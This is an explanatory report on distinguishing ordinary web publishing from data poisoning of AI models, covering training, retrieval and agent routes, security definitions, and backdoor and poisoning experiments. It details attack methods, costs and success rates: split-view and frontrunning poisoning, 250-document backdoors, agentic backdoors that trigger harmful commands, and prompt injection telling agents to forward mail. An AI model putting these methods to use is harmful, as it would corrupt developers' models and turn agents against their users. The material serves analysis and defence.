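# Where ordinary publishing ends and data poisoning begins

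## How web pages reach AI models, and who has to judge them

Data poisoning means inserting or changing training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker who breaks into a developer's files and alters them is a clear case. Poisoning is harder to identify on the public web because companies train language models on pages that anyone can write. Every publisher is therefore a possible supplier of training data, and someone has to decide which pages are ordinary publishing and which are poison.

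Suppose a man writes on his personal site that a manufacturer has recalled its electric kettle because it catches fire. There was no recall; he misread a notice about another product. A woman posts the same sentence on another site, knowing it is false, because she wants chatbots to repeat it to people who ask which kettle to buy. A crawler (a program that fetches web pages for search, archives or AI training) would collect both pages in the same way. Because the sentence is identical, its wording gives no basis for calling only her page poisoning. The cases differ in what each author knew and wanted, perhaps in how many copies she posted and where, and in what happened afterwards.

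Either page can affect an AI system by three routes. A developer may train a model on it, a chatbot may fetch it while answering a question, or an agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user) may read it and act. What the page can change, how soon and for how long all depend on the route, as do most later judgements about harm and blame.

### Training

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from web page to training data into stages controlled by different people. The site's owner controls what outsiders can add to a page. Whoever runs the crawler decides what it fetches and how to convert that to plain text, and the model's developer decides what stays in the training data.

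Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes archives of the web, does much of the fetching for everybody. It releases a new archive about every month, and its October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. Developers also run their own crawlers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl and GPTBot, the company's training crawler. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl and a crawler named ClaudeBot.

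Software then extracts the main text and discards menus, footers and advertisements. Next, curation filters the crawled pages and removes duplicates to produce a pretraining corpus, the very large body of text or images from which a model first learns. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes one English-language corpus built from the Common Crawl snapshots of 2013 to 2024. Deleting exact copies cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult sites cut that to 39.1 billion, before more cleaning and selection.

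Further filters usually score the form of the writing. The filters Graf and colleagues describe for Dolma 3, a public corpus, check length, repetition, language and general quality, among other things. None of them checks whether a statement is true, so a false recall notice in decent English has to meet the same criteria as a true one. The largest companies publish less about their methods. Anthropic mentions "deduplication and classification" for its Claude Fable 5.1 model but gives no further detail of either.

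During training, the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting the text in the corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model family trained on Dolma 3, reports a first stage of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources, followed by smaller stages on selected material. A single page is a tiny part of such a corpus, but its share alone does not determine whether it can matter, which is an empirical question.

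A page used in training can change what a model says or recommends to all its later users, including those who never ask it to search the web. Graf and colleagues distinguish an adversary who wants to reach those users, like the woman with the kettle, from one who wants to make the model itself worse. The second kind might plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the model might answer normally until a prompt contains an odd phrase, and then produce nonsense. A developer who tests the model without that phrase won't see the problem.

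A web page can take months to influence a released AI model, and its influence can then last a year or more. OpenAI crawled pages for GPT-6 Astra until about May 2026 and placed the model on the European market on 3 September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists June 2026 as the end of that model's training data, 1 September 2026 as its release date, and 1 September 2027 as the earliest date it could be retired.

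A published page is also hard to withdraw from training data. OpenAI's collection period for GPT-6 Astra begins around March 2013, so a page that its author deleted a decade ago may still be in use. Anthropic tells site owners that blocking ClaudeBot signals only that their site's future material should stay out of training. Graf and colleagues warn that repairing a poisoned model may require retraining from scratch. A falsehood could in principle persist even after the model is retired, because developers can train new models on the output of older ones, as OpenAI did when it used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data for Astra.

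### Retrieval

Retrieval means fetching pages when a user asks a question, so that they shape the answer without changing the model's parameters. According to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), the system finds web documents that match the query, appends them to the user's prompt, and has the model write its answer from them. The woman's page can affect an answer in this way only if the search returns it, in which case the chatbot may report the recall.

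A page can therefore affect answers within days or even minutes of being published, and it stops affecting them when it disappears or the search no longer returns it. OpenAI tells site owners that its search takes about 24 hours to adjust to a change in robots.txt, the file in which a website states which crawlers may fetch which pages. This shows that search works on a different timescale from training, although it doesn't measure how fast a new page reaches an answer. A harmful page is also easier to deal with in search than in training, because the company that runs the search can exclude the page without changing the model.

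Both companies give their bots separate names by purpose, so a site's access logs often show which route a page has entered.

| Company | Training | Search | Visit at a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |

A crawler's name is an imperfect guide to its purpose. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search. Other operators run one crawler for everything. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports on traffic through Cloudflare, a network company that handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for AI training, and crawlers that mix training with search or agent use made up over 36% of activity.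 Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it has a commercial interest in the complaint that site owners cannot tell what a mixed-purpose crawler is collecting pages for. The complaint is still relevant to judging intent, because text written only to influence live search answers may also end up in a training corpus, without its author intending that.

Retrieved text can also enter training data indirectly, through users' conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations, subject to users' settings and opt-outs, and a conversation may contain an answer that the chatbot drew from the false page.

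### Agents

*FP-Agent* (2026) describes AI browsing agents as bots that browse the web autonomously for users. They work through real browsers and do things that people normally do, so they are much harder than older bots to tell from human visitors. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training crawlers away from password-protected pages, but an agent in a user's browser may have the user's passwords. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) lists credentials, email, calendars and financial accounts among the things these agents can reach, and notes that they can act for their users.

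A page that an agent reads can change something outside the AI system. An agent shopping for a kettle might find a false recall notice and buy another brand. A worse page would contain prompt injection, which is text that an AI system reads as an instruction although its user did not give it, such as a command to forward the user's mail. The effect can follow within seconds, and deleting the text afterward does not undo a payment the agent has made or retrieve mail it has sent.

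### Push and pull

A publisher's role can be active or passive, and the usual terms for these are push and pull. In a push, the publisher sends data to someone's system, for example by uploading false records to a developer's database or emailing a booby-trapped file to an address where an AI assistant reads the mail. In a pull, the publisher leaves the data on a page and someone else's crawler fetches it, as with both kettle pages.

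Graf and colleagues study an adversary in this weaker position, who has no access to the developer's code or data and does not know which pages a crawler will take. They call this adversary's influence on the corpus "indirect and probabilistic". The collector decides whether to visit a page, keep it and train on it, which weakens any claim that the publisher did something to the developer's computers. The publisher can still be at fault, since a person may put up harmful material and count on someone collecting it.

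Some cases involve both a push and a pull. A person who posts a false comment on a stranger's blog pushes text onto the blog, and a crawler then pulls it from there, so the blog's owner and the developer may have quite different complaints about the same act. A crawler may also pull text against the publisher's stated wishes. Cloudflare reports that training crawlers often ignore robots.txt directives, and a developer whose crawler did so has weak grounds to complain about the text it collected.

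### Four people who judge the page

The developer decides whether to keep or drop a page, usually by a rule that covers millions of pages at once. Losing one harmless page makes almost no difference, though a rule that drops too many leaves the model without information on the subjects they covered. Keeping a poisoned page may mean retraining the model. A developer can therefore sensibly drop pages on suspicion, and has little reason to care what their writers intended, since a kettle page that is wrong by honest mistake is as false as one written to poison the model. A company's power to drop a page also depends on its role. Sadeddine and colleagues distinguish the company that trains a model from the provider that offers it to the public. A provider that did no training can exclude a page from retrieval but cannot remove it from the training corpus.

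The kettle's manufacturer has to decide whether to sue over lost sales, and the developer whether to sue over the expense of cleaning its data. A weak suit would waste legal fees and months of work, and the ruling might help the next defendant. If they don't sue, they bear the loss themselves. The manufacturer would also find its case harder to prove, because the developer holds the best evidence that a page reached a model.

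A prosecutor decides whether to charge the author with a crime, and the worst harm from a mistake falls on someone else. Wrongly accused publishers may lose money and reputation even if acquitted, and their freedom if convicted. Other people who publish strange or satirical things may become afraid to do so. Declining to charge a real attacker also does harm, by allowing further attacks on more victims. The prosecutor needs much firmer proof than the developer does of what the woman knew and wanted.

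A regulator writes a rule for pages that do not yet exist, so an error in it affects every case the rule covers. Too broad a rule catches jokes and ordinary marketing, while a narrow one shows attackers what remains lawful. Rules can also apply to developers. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) examines the requirement in the European Union's AI Act that developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content. The summary is meant to make the data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, including those under copyright and data protection law. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra follows the official template, but its answer on the most relevant domain names lists only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. The kettle's manufacturer could not tell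 from it whether either page was in the corpus.

These people can judge the same page differently without any of them being wrong. For example, a developer may quickly drop the woman's page, while a prosecutor with the same facts may properly do nothing.

### The order of the checks

Five checks lead from a suspicious page to a decision:

1. Does the page fit a technical definition of poisoning, official or academic?
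2. Could it have changed a model's behaviour or an answer, given the route it took?
3. Does computer-misuse or property law reach what the publisher did? In the United States the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against computer intrusion and damage.
4. Did the crawler have permission to fetch the page?
5. Does the law protect the page as speech?

A developer who only wants a clean corpus can often stop after the second check, but a prosecutor has to complete them all. The checks are hardest to apply to images that artists have altered to mislead models, crawler traps (software that answers crawlers with endless generated pages), pages that manipulate search, and pages that give AI systems instructions. Any general line between publishing and poisoning has to work tolerably well in all four cases.

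## Checking a page against the security definitions of poisoning

Security bodies define data poisoning differently, so the same page can count as poisoning under one definition and ordinary publishing under another. The definitions differ on up to five elements: who acts, what that person does, what they control, what they intend, and what effect follows.

The most detailed definition comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes an attack in which an adversary "controls a subset of the training data" by inserting or modifying samples, which are single items of training data such as images or documents.

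*AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It describes malicious actors who corrupt a model's learning through poisoning, including the "intentional insertion of inaccurate or misleading information in AI training datasets".

The EU's AI Act defines data poisoning only in passing. Article 15(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, calls for measures against "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)".

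Two more definitions come from catalogues that security staff use. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a list of attack techniques against AI. The ATLAS entry *Poison Training Data* covers adversaries who modify data or its labels to embed weaknesses that a trigger activates later. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the main security risks of language-model applications. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025) defines poisoning as manipulating data "to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors, or biases".

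| Definition | Actor | Act | Control | Intent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | An adversary | Inserting or modifying samples | Part of the training data | Implied by "adversary" | None required |
| NSA and partners | Malicious actors | Corrupting training data, for example with false information | Not stated | Required | Possible harm to the model |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Unauthorised third parties | Trying to manipulate the training data | Not stated | Implied by "trying" | None required |
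| MITRE | Adversaries | Modifying data or labels | Access to the system or its suppliers | To embed a weakness | A weakness that a trigger activates |
| OWASP | Not stated | Manipulating data | Not stated | To introduce a weakness or bias | None required |

### Types of poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning attacks mainly by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning makes the whole model unreliable. In an early example from 2008, researchers wrote spam emails with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A spam filter that learned from these emails then blocked more genuine messages. Owners can usually detect such attacks because the model's scores on standard tests drop sharply.

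Targeted poisoning changes a model's output in a few cases the attacker has picked. The woman who posted the false kettle recall wants something like this, one wrong answer about one product. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". A model that is wrong about a single kettle can still score well on general tests.

Backdoor poisoning trains a model to give a wrong output when its input contains a trigger. In 2017 a group of researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels. The trained model then assigned any picture containing the patch to the class they had chosen. For this attack to work, someone must plant the trigger in the training data, and someone must later include it in an input to the model. Publishing a web page can accomplish only the first step.

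In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls a training example but somebody else supplies its label, which is the correct answer attached to the example, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. This limit on the attacker's power can be combined with the other types of poisoning. It applies to an artist who uploads an altered drawing if another person writes the caption. The idea fits web text poorly because a language model learns to predict the text itself, so the author of a page writes both the example and the answer. The NIST index lists clean-label attacks only for predictive systems, such as spam filters, and not for systems that generate text or images.

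MITRE's *Erode Dataset Integrity* entry also recognises harm to the people who prepare the data. It covers manipulation that makes a dataset less useful or less trusted, or makes its users waste resources on correcting errors. A developer could suffer all of this even if its staff found the bad pages before training and no model changed. Whether such harm counts as "damage" in law is a separate question.

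### Adversaries and honest mistakes

NIST's taxonomy excludes flaws that arise without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, and describes attacks on a predictive system's availability or integrity as "deliberate interference". The man who misread a recall notice is therefore outside the definition. It is harder to decide who counts as an adversary, and the NIST glossary has no entry for the word. A kettle maker that writes web pages hoping chatbots will recommend its product wants to change a model's output, but it may not wish the developer any harm.

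Vassilev and colleagues' description of an integrity violation gives part of an answer. In their account, the attacker forces the system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce what the attacker wants. A false recall notice does that, but a truthful advertisement doesn't obviously do so, because a model that repeats true facts about a kettle is working properly.

The joint guidance is less consistent. Its passage on false information requires intentional insertion, which rules out treating every false page as poison. But the guidance pairs "inaccurate or maliciously modified" data throughout and warns that third-party material may be wrong by accident or by design, which could suggest otherwise. It is also unclear what the author must intend. A satirist deliberately writes and publishes something untrue, usually without thinking about AI training. The more natural reading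 is that the author must intend the falsehood to reach a dataset, which excludes the satirist and includes the woman with the kettle.

The NSA and its partners also offer a rule of thumb for telling an attack from data drift, the gradual change in the data a working system receives. Slow changes suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. This may help the operator of a live system, but it reveals little about the author of a page. It can also mislead the operator, since one of the guide's examples of drift, a data feed switching from miles to kilometres, would be abrupt.

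OWASP blurs the line in another way. Its definition implies a purpose, but its examples of the risk include unverified training data and users who unknowingly enter confidential information, neither of which involves anyone trying to poison a model.

The AI Act separates the two problems more cleanly. Article 15(4) covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while Article 15(5) covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system by exploiting its vulnerabilities. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that machine-learning research similarly distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unintended changes in output. The two kettle pages could therefore have the same effect on a system but fall under different paragraphs. "Unauthorised" is harder to apply to the open web, because the woman is authorised to edit her own site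 but not to alter the developer's model, and Article 15(5) does not specify which authorisation matters.

### Control of the training data

The word "control" makes the NIST definition too broad. If Common Crawl archives the man's page and a developer trains on it, the man has controlled a tiny subset of the training data, because he wrote every word of that sample. The same is true of everyone whose page ends up in a corpus. Only the word "adversary" excludes them, so whether a page counts as poisoning depends almost entirely on intent, and the page alone may give little evidence of that.

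Some attackers have control in a much stronger sense. The joint guidance describes split-view poisoning, which exploits datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and replace what the dataset's users will download. The NSA and its partners estimate that an effective attack costs roughly $1,000 for many datasets and as little as $60 for COYO-700M. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot captures the edit before volunteers can correct it. The guidance cites an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

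These attackers know where or when a collector will take the data. An ordinary publisher doesn't, and neither does the adversary Graf and colleagues study. Buying expired domains to reach a particular dataset also takes some effort, which is evidence of intent.

MITRE's definition is narrower on this point. It covers poisoned data that arrives through a compromised supplier or after the adversary has gained access to the victim's system. Publishing a page on one's own site involves no such access, but the supplier route is broader. MITRE's *Data* entry counts large public datasets as part of the supply chain, and *Publish Poisoned Datasets* lists releasing a poisoned dataset publicly as a technique. Both entries concern whole datasets, so a single page fits them poorly, even if a crawler later adds it to one.

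Vassilev and colleagues describe three real attacks, but these don't settle whether publishing a page counts as poisoning, because each involved sending data directly to a system that kept learning from what it received. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in under 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to confuse Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, and caused it to misclassify that family of ransomware.

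### Retrieved pages and instructions to agents

Most of these definitions cover only training. The AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's annotated text, defines training data as data used for training a system "through fitting its learnable parameters". This definition excludes pages that a system only retrieves, even if they badly mislead the user.

NIST treats such pages separately, as indirect prompt injection. The attacker has "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that a model takes in while it is running. A sentence in a document can work as a command because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. The attacker is a third party, and the victim is often the system's user. According to Vassilev and colleagues, injected text can stop a chatbot from using its search tool, make it misreport a source, or make it leak private data.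 An attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to run code on the user's system.

A false page that gives no instructions does not fit neatly under either heading. When a chatbot retrieves the woman's recall notice, the notice contains no commands and has not been used in training. NIST does list "knowledge base poisoning", the planting of documents in a collection that a chatbot searches, but classifies it as indirect prompt injection. The notice probably belongs there, since it works through the same control over retrieved material. An analyst who uses either term should explain it, because most readers will assume that "injection" involves a hidden command and "poisoning" involves training.

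OWASP's definition extends further into retrieval because it covers embedding data, which is text converted into lists of numbers that search systems use to find related passages. Someone who plants a document in a company's searchable store could therefore be poisoning data in OWASP's sense, even though the model doesn't change. OWASP has separate entries for prompt injection and for weaknesses in embeddings, but one of its poisoning scenarios uses prompt injection to bias a model's output. Another OWASP guide, *Input threats*, classes prompt injection as an attack on systems already in use.

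SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) reports that prompt injection ranks first on the latest OWASP list and that data and model poisoning is still a separate category. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) dates the list to 4 August. A page containing instructions for agents is best classified as prompt injection. If a crawler also collects the page for training, the analyst has to check it against the poisoning definitions too.

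### Duties on the owners of AI systems

The definitions are loose about publishers because they were written for other readers. The NIST taxonomy is for those who design, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. It is voluntary and states that it creates no legal standard and no defence under any law, so neither side in a lawsuit can treat a match with its wording as proof of wrongdoing or innocence.

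The joint guidance makes organisations that use AI responsible for keeping both malicious and inaccurate material out of their data. It advises those without the resources to check web-crawled datasets not to use them for now. It also suggests trusting a captioned image only if the same pair appears on many websites. This makes an attack harder but doesn't check whether a caption is honest. The rule would discard a true caption that appears on one site and keep a false one that enough sites had copied.

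OWASP's (2026) announcement of the new list also includes advice for an agent's owner. In it, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity recommends limiting what "a fooled agent can reach before it acts". The owner can do this without knowing who fooled the agent or why.

Article 15 of the AI Act, the only one of the five that is law, also places the duty on the AI system and its provider. It requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to attacks, and a recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute makes the providers of those systems responsible for the security measures. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as filtering job applications, and those built into some regulated products. A general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because it is large, and Article 55 sets separate requirements for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

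Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of the technical standards that would help providers show compliance are still unfinished. Even once the duties apply, publishing a poisoned page will not breach Article 15, so a prosecutor would need a different law.

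### Six pages

The table below applies the definitions to six pages. It assumes that each page reached a training corpus and, for the AI Act column, that a provider used the corpus to train a high-risk system. "Unclear" means the wording supports more than one answer.

| Page | NIST | Joint guidance | AI Act, 15(5) | MITRE | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error: the man's kettle recall | No | No | No | No | Unclear |
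| Satire: a joke recall of a kettle that whistles out of tune | No | Unclear | No | No | Unclear |
| Advertisement: a true but flattering page that its maker hopes chatbots will repeat | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Altered image: a drawing changed to mislead models trained on it | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, as erosion | Yes |
| False code: broken programs shown only to bots, to make models worse at coding | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, as erosion | Yes |
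| Backdoor trigger: pages that pair an odd phrase with nonsense, to plant a response | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |

In the OWASP column, the honest error and the joke are both the kind of unverified material that OWASP lists as a risk, although nobody manipulated any data to plant a bias. A developer may reasonably remove both pages under that entry, but it would be a mistake to then describe the people who wrote them as attackers.

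The advertisement is the hardest of the six to classify. Its maker wants to influence what models say, and an analyst could call the result a bias in OWASP's sense. The joint guidance would probably exclude the page as long as it is neither inaccurate nor misleading. If the maker added an invented safety award, the page would be much more like the woman's recall notice, although a crawler wouldn't distinguish between the two versions.

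The altered image meets most of the definitions, even if the artist only wants to stop companies from copying a style. No definition makes an exception for self-defence or for work that a crawler took against the artist's wishes. The joint guidance comes close to describing the technique when it warns of edits that look valid to human reviewers and affect "machine understanding". MITRE's erosion entry fits better than its main entry, because an altered drawing need not contain a trigger.

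Whether the false code fits the definitions depends on the purpose given in the table. A site owner might serve the same broken programs only to keep bots busy and away from the real pages, without caring whether anyone trains on them. It would then be unclear whether the code meets NIST's definition, but MITRE's erosion entry might still apply because of the work the code causes.

Whether a page counts as poisoning can also depend on whether a crawler collects it. NIST's definition requires control of some training data, so a page that never enters a training corpus doesn't meet it. The AI Act and MITRE both cover attempts, so a page meant to plant a backdoor could still count under either, even if no crawler collects it.

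Even the backdoor page can't be identified as poisoning from its contents alone. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from patterns that occur naturally in data. Fans of a comedy show might answer its catchphrase with the same nonsense on hundreds of forums, and a model could learn that link just as it would learn a planted one. To tell the two apart, an analyst would have to find out who wrote the pages and why.

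## Testing whether a page could have changed a model

An author's purpose reveals little about a page's effect on a model, and vice versa. The woman with the kettle may have wanted every chatbot to repeat her false recall notice, but she has changed none of them if no crawler has visited her site. The man made an honest mistake, yet a model may learn it if a hundred forums copy his notice.

A law that punishes attempts may not require proof of an effect, but a manufacturer that wants compensation has to show that the page affected the model. The best evidence would come from comparing a model trained with the page to one trained without it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, write the difference as f(θ₋z) − f(θ), where z is the page, θ is the parameters of the model trained on everything, and θ₋z is the parameters of the model trained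 without z. The function f measures the behaviour in dispute, such as how often the model reports a recall. Training involves random choices, so a fair test needs several models of each kind.

For retrieval, a provider can run a similar test with little compute by asking the same question many times with the page available and then with it excluded. For training, repeating the whole process to test one page would take an enormous amount of compute. Researchers instead plant known text in the training data of smaller models and measure what changes.

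### Backdoors from 250 documents

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and trained three models for each combination of settings.

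The planted backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

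Souly and colleagues put the 250 documents straight into the training data, so their experiment doesn't show how many web pages would get that far. They also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. Both experiments tested reactions to a trigger, so they don't show that 250 pages could make a model say a kettle had been recalled.

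Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, directly tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives clean post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a harmful command. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the smaller models. With the other trigger, the largest model's rate was 10.5%.

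The team's controls are an example of good evidence that poisoned data caused a model's behavior. Models trained without the poison never issued the command, and poisoned models almost never did so without the trigger. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

The main experiment used about 100 million tokens of poison, far more than the 420,000 in the earlier experiment's 250 documents. But the 4-billion-parameter model still showed some effect when the poisoned share fell to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

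Making a model worse in general is a different matter, because the damage depends on the poisoned share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

Δ(ε) = P(poisoned) / P(clean) − 1 ≈ C εᵃ

C and a are constants fitted to the results, and both change with the model's size and the length of training. If the effect of poison on training were mathematically smooth, a would normally be 2, and halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted values were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which rare examples contain much of the useful information. In that model, limiting the influence of extreme examples keeps out some poison but also loses some of that information.

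If a is positive, a fixed number of bad pages does less general damage as their share of the corpus shrinks. A developer who blames one site for making its model worse overall should therefore have to show how much of the corpus came from that site, but a tiny share is no defence against a claim that the site introduced a backdoor.

### From a web page to a corpus

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how poison could reach training data. One method was split-view poisoning through expired domains. For about $60, an attacker in 2023 could have controlled about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned images.

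The researchers bought some of the expired domains that ten datasets linked to and recorded who requested the missing files. They returned only an error message, but over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, and a model trained on that copy put a chosen image in the wrong category in 60% of trials.

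The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used the method and found none. The only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was running advertisements on it. Six of the ten datasets later adopted checks that detect altered files. The study shows that the attack was feasible and cheap in 2023, but not that anyone had carried it out.

An attacker can use a published list to see which addresses to buy, but an outsider who posts comments on other people's websites has no such list. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would reach a corpus by multiplying three probabilities, each conditional on the previous step.

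| Step | How they measured it | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The page is open to comments | Signs of a comment system on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl | 3.4% |
| The text is captured | Planted comments left after software extracted the main text | 71.9% |
| The text is not filtered | Pages left after filters based on those for Dolma 3 | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 | about 0.13% |

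The last step combines three filters. General rules on matters such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, language rules kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality score kept 47.1% of what was left. The team replaced comments in archived copies of pages, rather than posting on real sites, and ran those copies through the software.

To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would need 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts. Most would fail because the page had no comment section, so an attacker who skipped those pages would need to post only about 6,300 comments. But many comment sections require an account. In the team's survey, about 23% of pages with a comment system allowed posting without one. If the other two probabilities stayed the same, an attacker who posted only on pages that didn't require an account would have to try about 820,000 pages chosen at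 random.

The calculation also combines two dissimilar experiments. The 250 documents in the backdoor study averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poisoned text. The figure of 190,000 puts the task within reach of automated posting, but completing it might not create a backdoor.

For a page on the author's own site, the first probability doesn't apply, since the author can write anything there. But the estimate starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so it leaves out the chance that a crawler never visits. The odds for the woman's new site might be better or far worse than those for a comment on a stranger's blog.

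Advertisements failed as a route because the crawler's text did not contain them. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% were empty placeholders that a browser fills only when it runs the page's code, which Common Crawl doesn't do. When the team used a crawler that runs the code, most advertisements loaded inside frames whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. A few slots contained readable text, but no advertiser had written it. The study covered advertisements sold through automated networks and excluded sponsored articles, so it doesn't show that a kettle maker's own promotional page would fail.

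### Planted opinions

Graf and colleagues also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included planted opinions, such as a claim that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50%. The table gives the results for the largest model.

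| Poisoned share of training tokens | None | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| After instruction tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

Instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations, removed most of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. These figures are for opinions formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the team removed the speaker labels, so that the text looked more like an ordinary comment, the largest model showed no lasting shift.

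Even the lowest dose, 0.001% of the training tokens, was large for one publisher. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that dose is roughly 520,000 tokens, or 10,000 comments. With one comment per page and a 0.13% chance of inclusion, an attacker would need nearly 8 million pages.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping more of the planted behaviour after post-training. This may be because clean training examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so the model has little chance to unlearn the backdoor. But the two teams also used different poison and different post-training, and neither tested a model above 4 billion parameters. Their evidence therefore doesn't support expert testimony that a planted opinion must survive in a large commercial model, or that it must fade.

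In the comment study, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments. The researchers did not consider the difference significant, so whether a page passed or was removed isn't evidence of whether it was honest or poisoned.

Some developers use a language model to rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and an unusual trigger phrase in 6.7%, but plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removed most of the poison that is easy to recognise and kept most of the kind that resembles an ordinary opinion. Developers can't rely on rewriting to determine what counts as poison, because a planted opinion and a sincere one may come out in the same words.

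### Presence, influence and loss

Someone seeking compensation for a poisoned model would have to prove that the page was in the training corpus, that it influenced the output, and that the output caused a loss.

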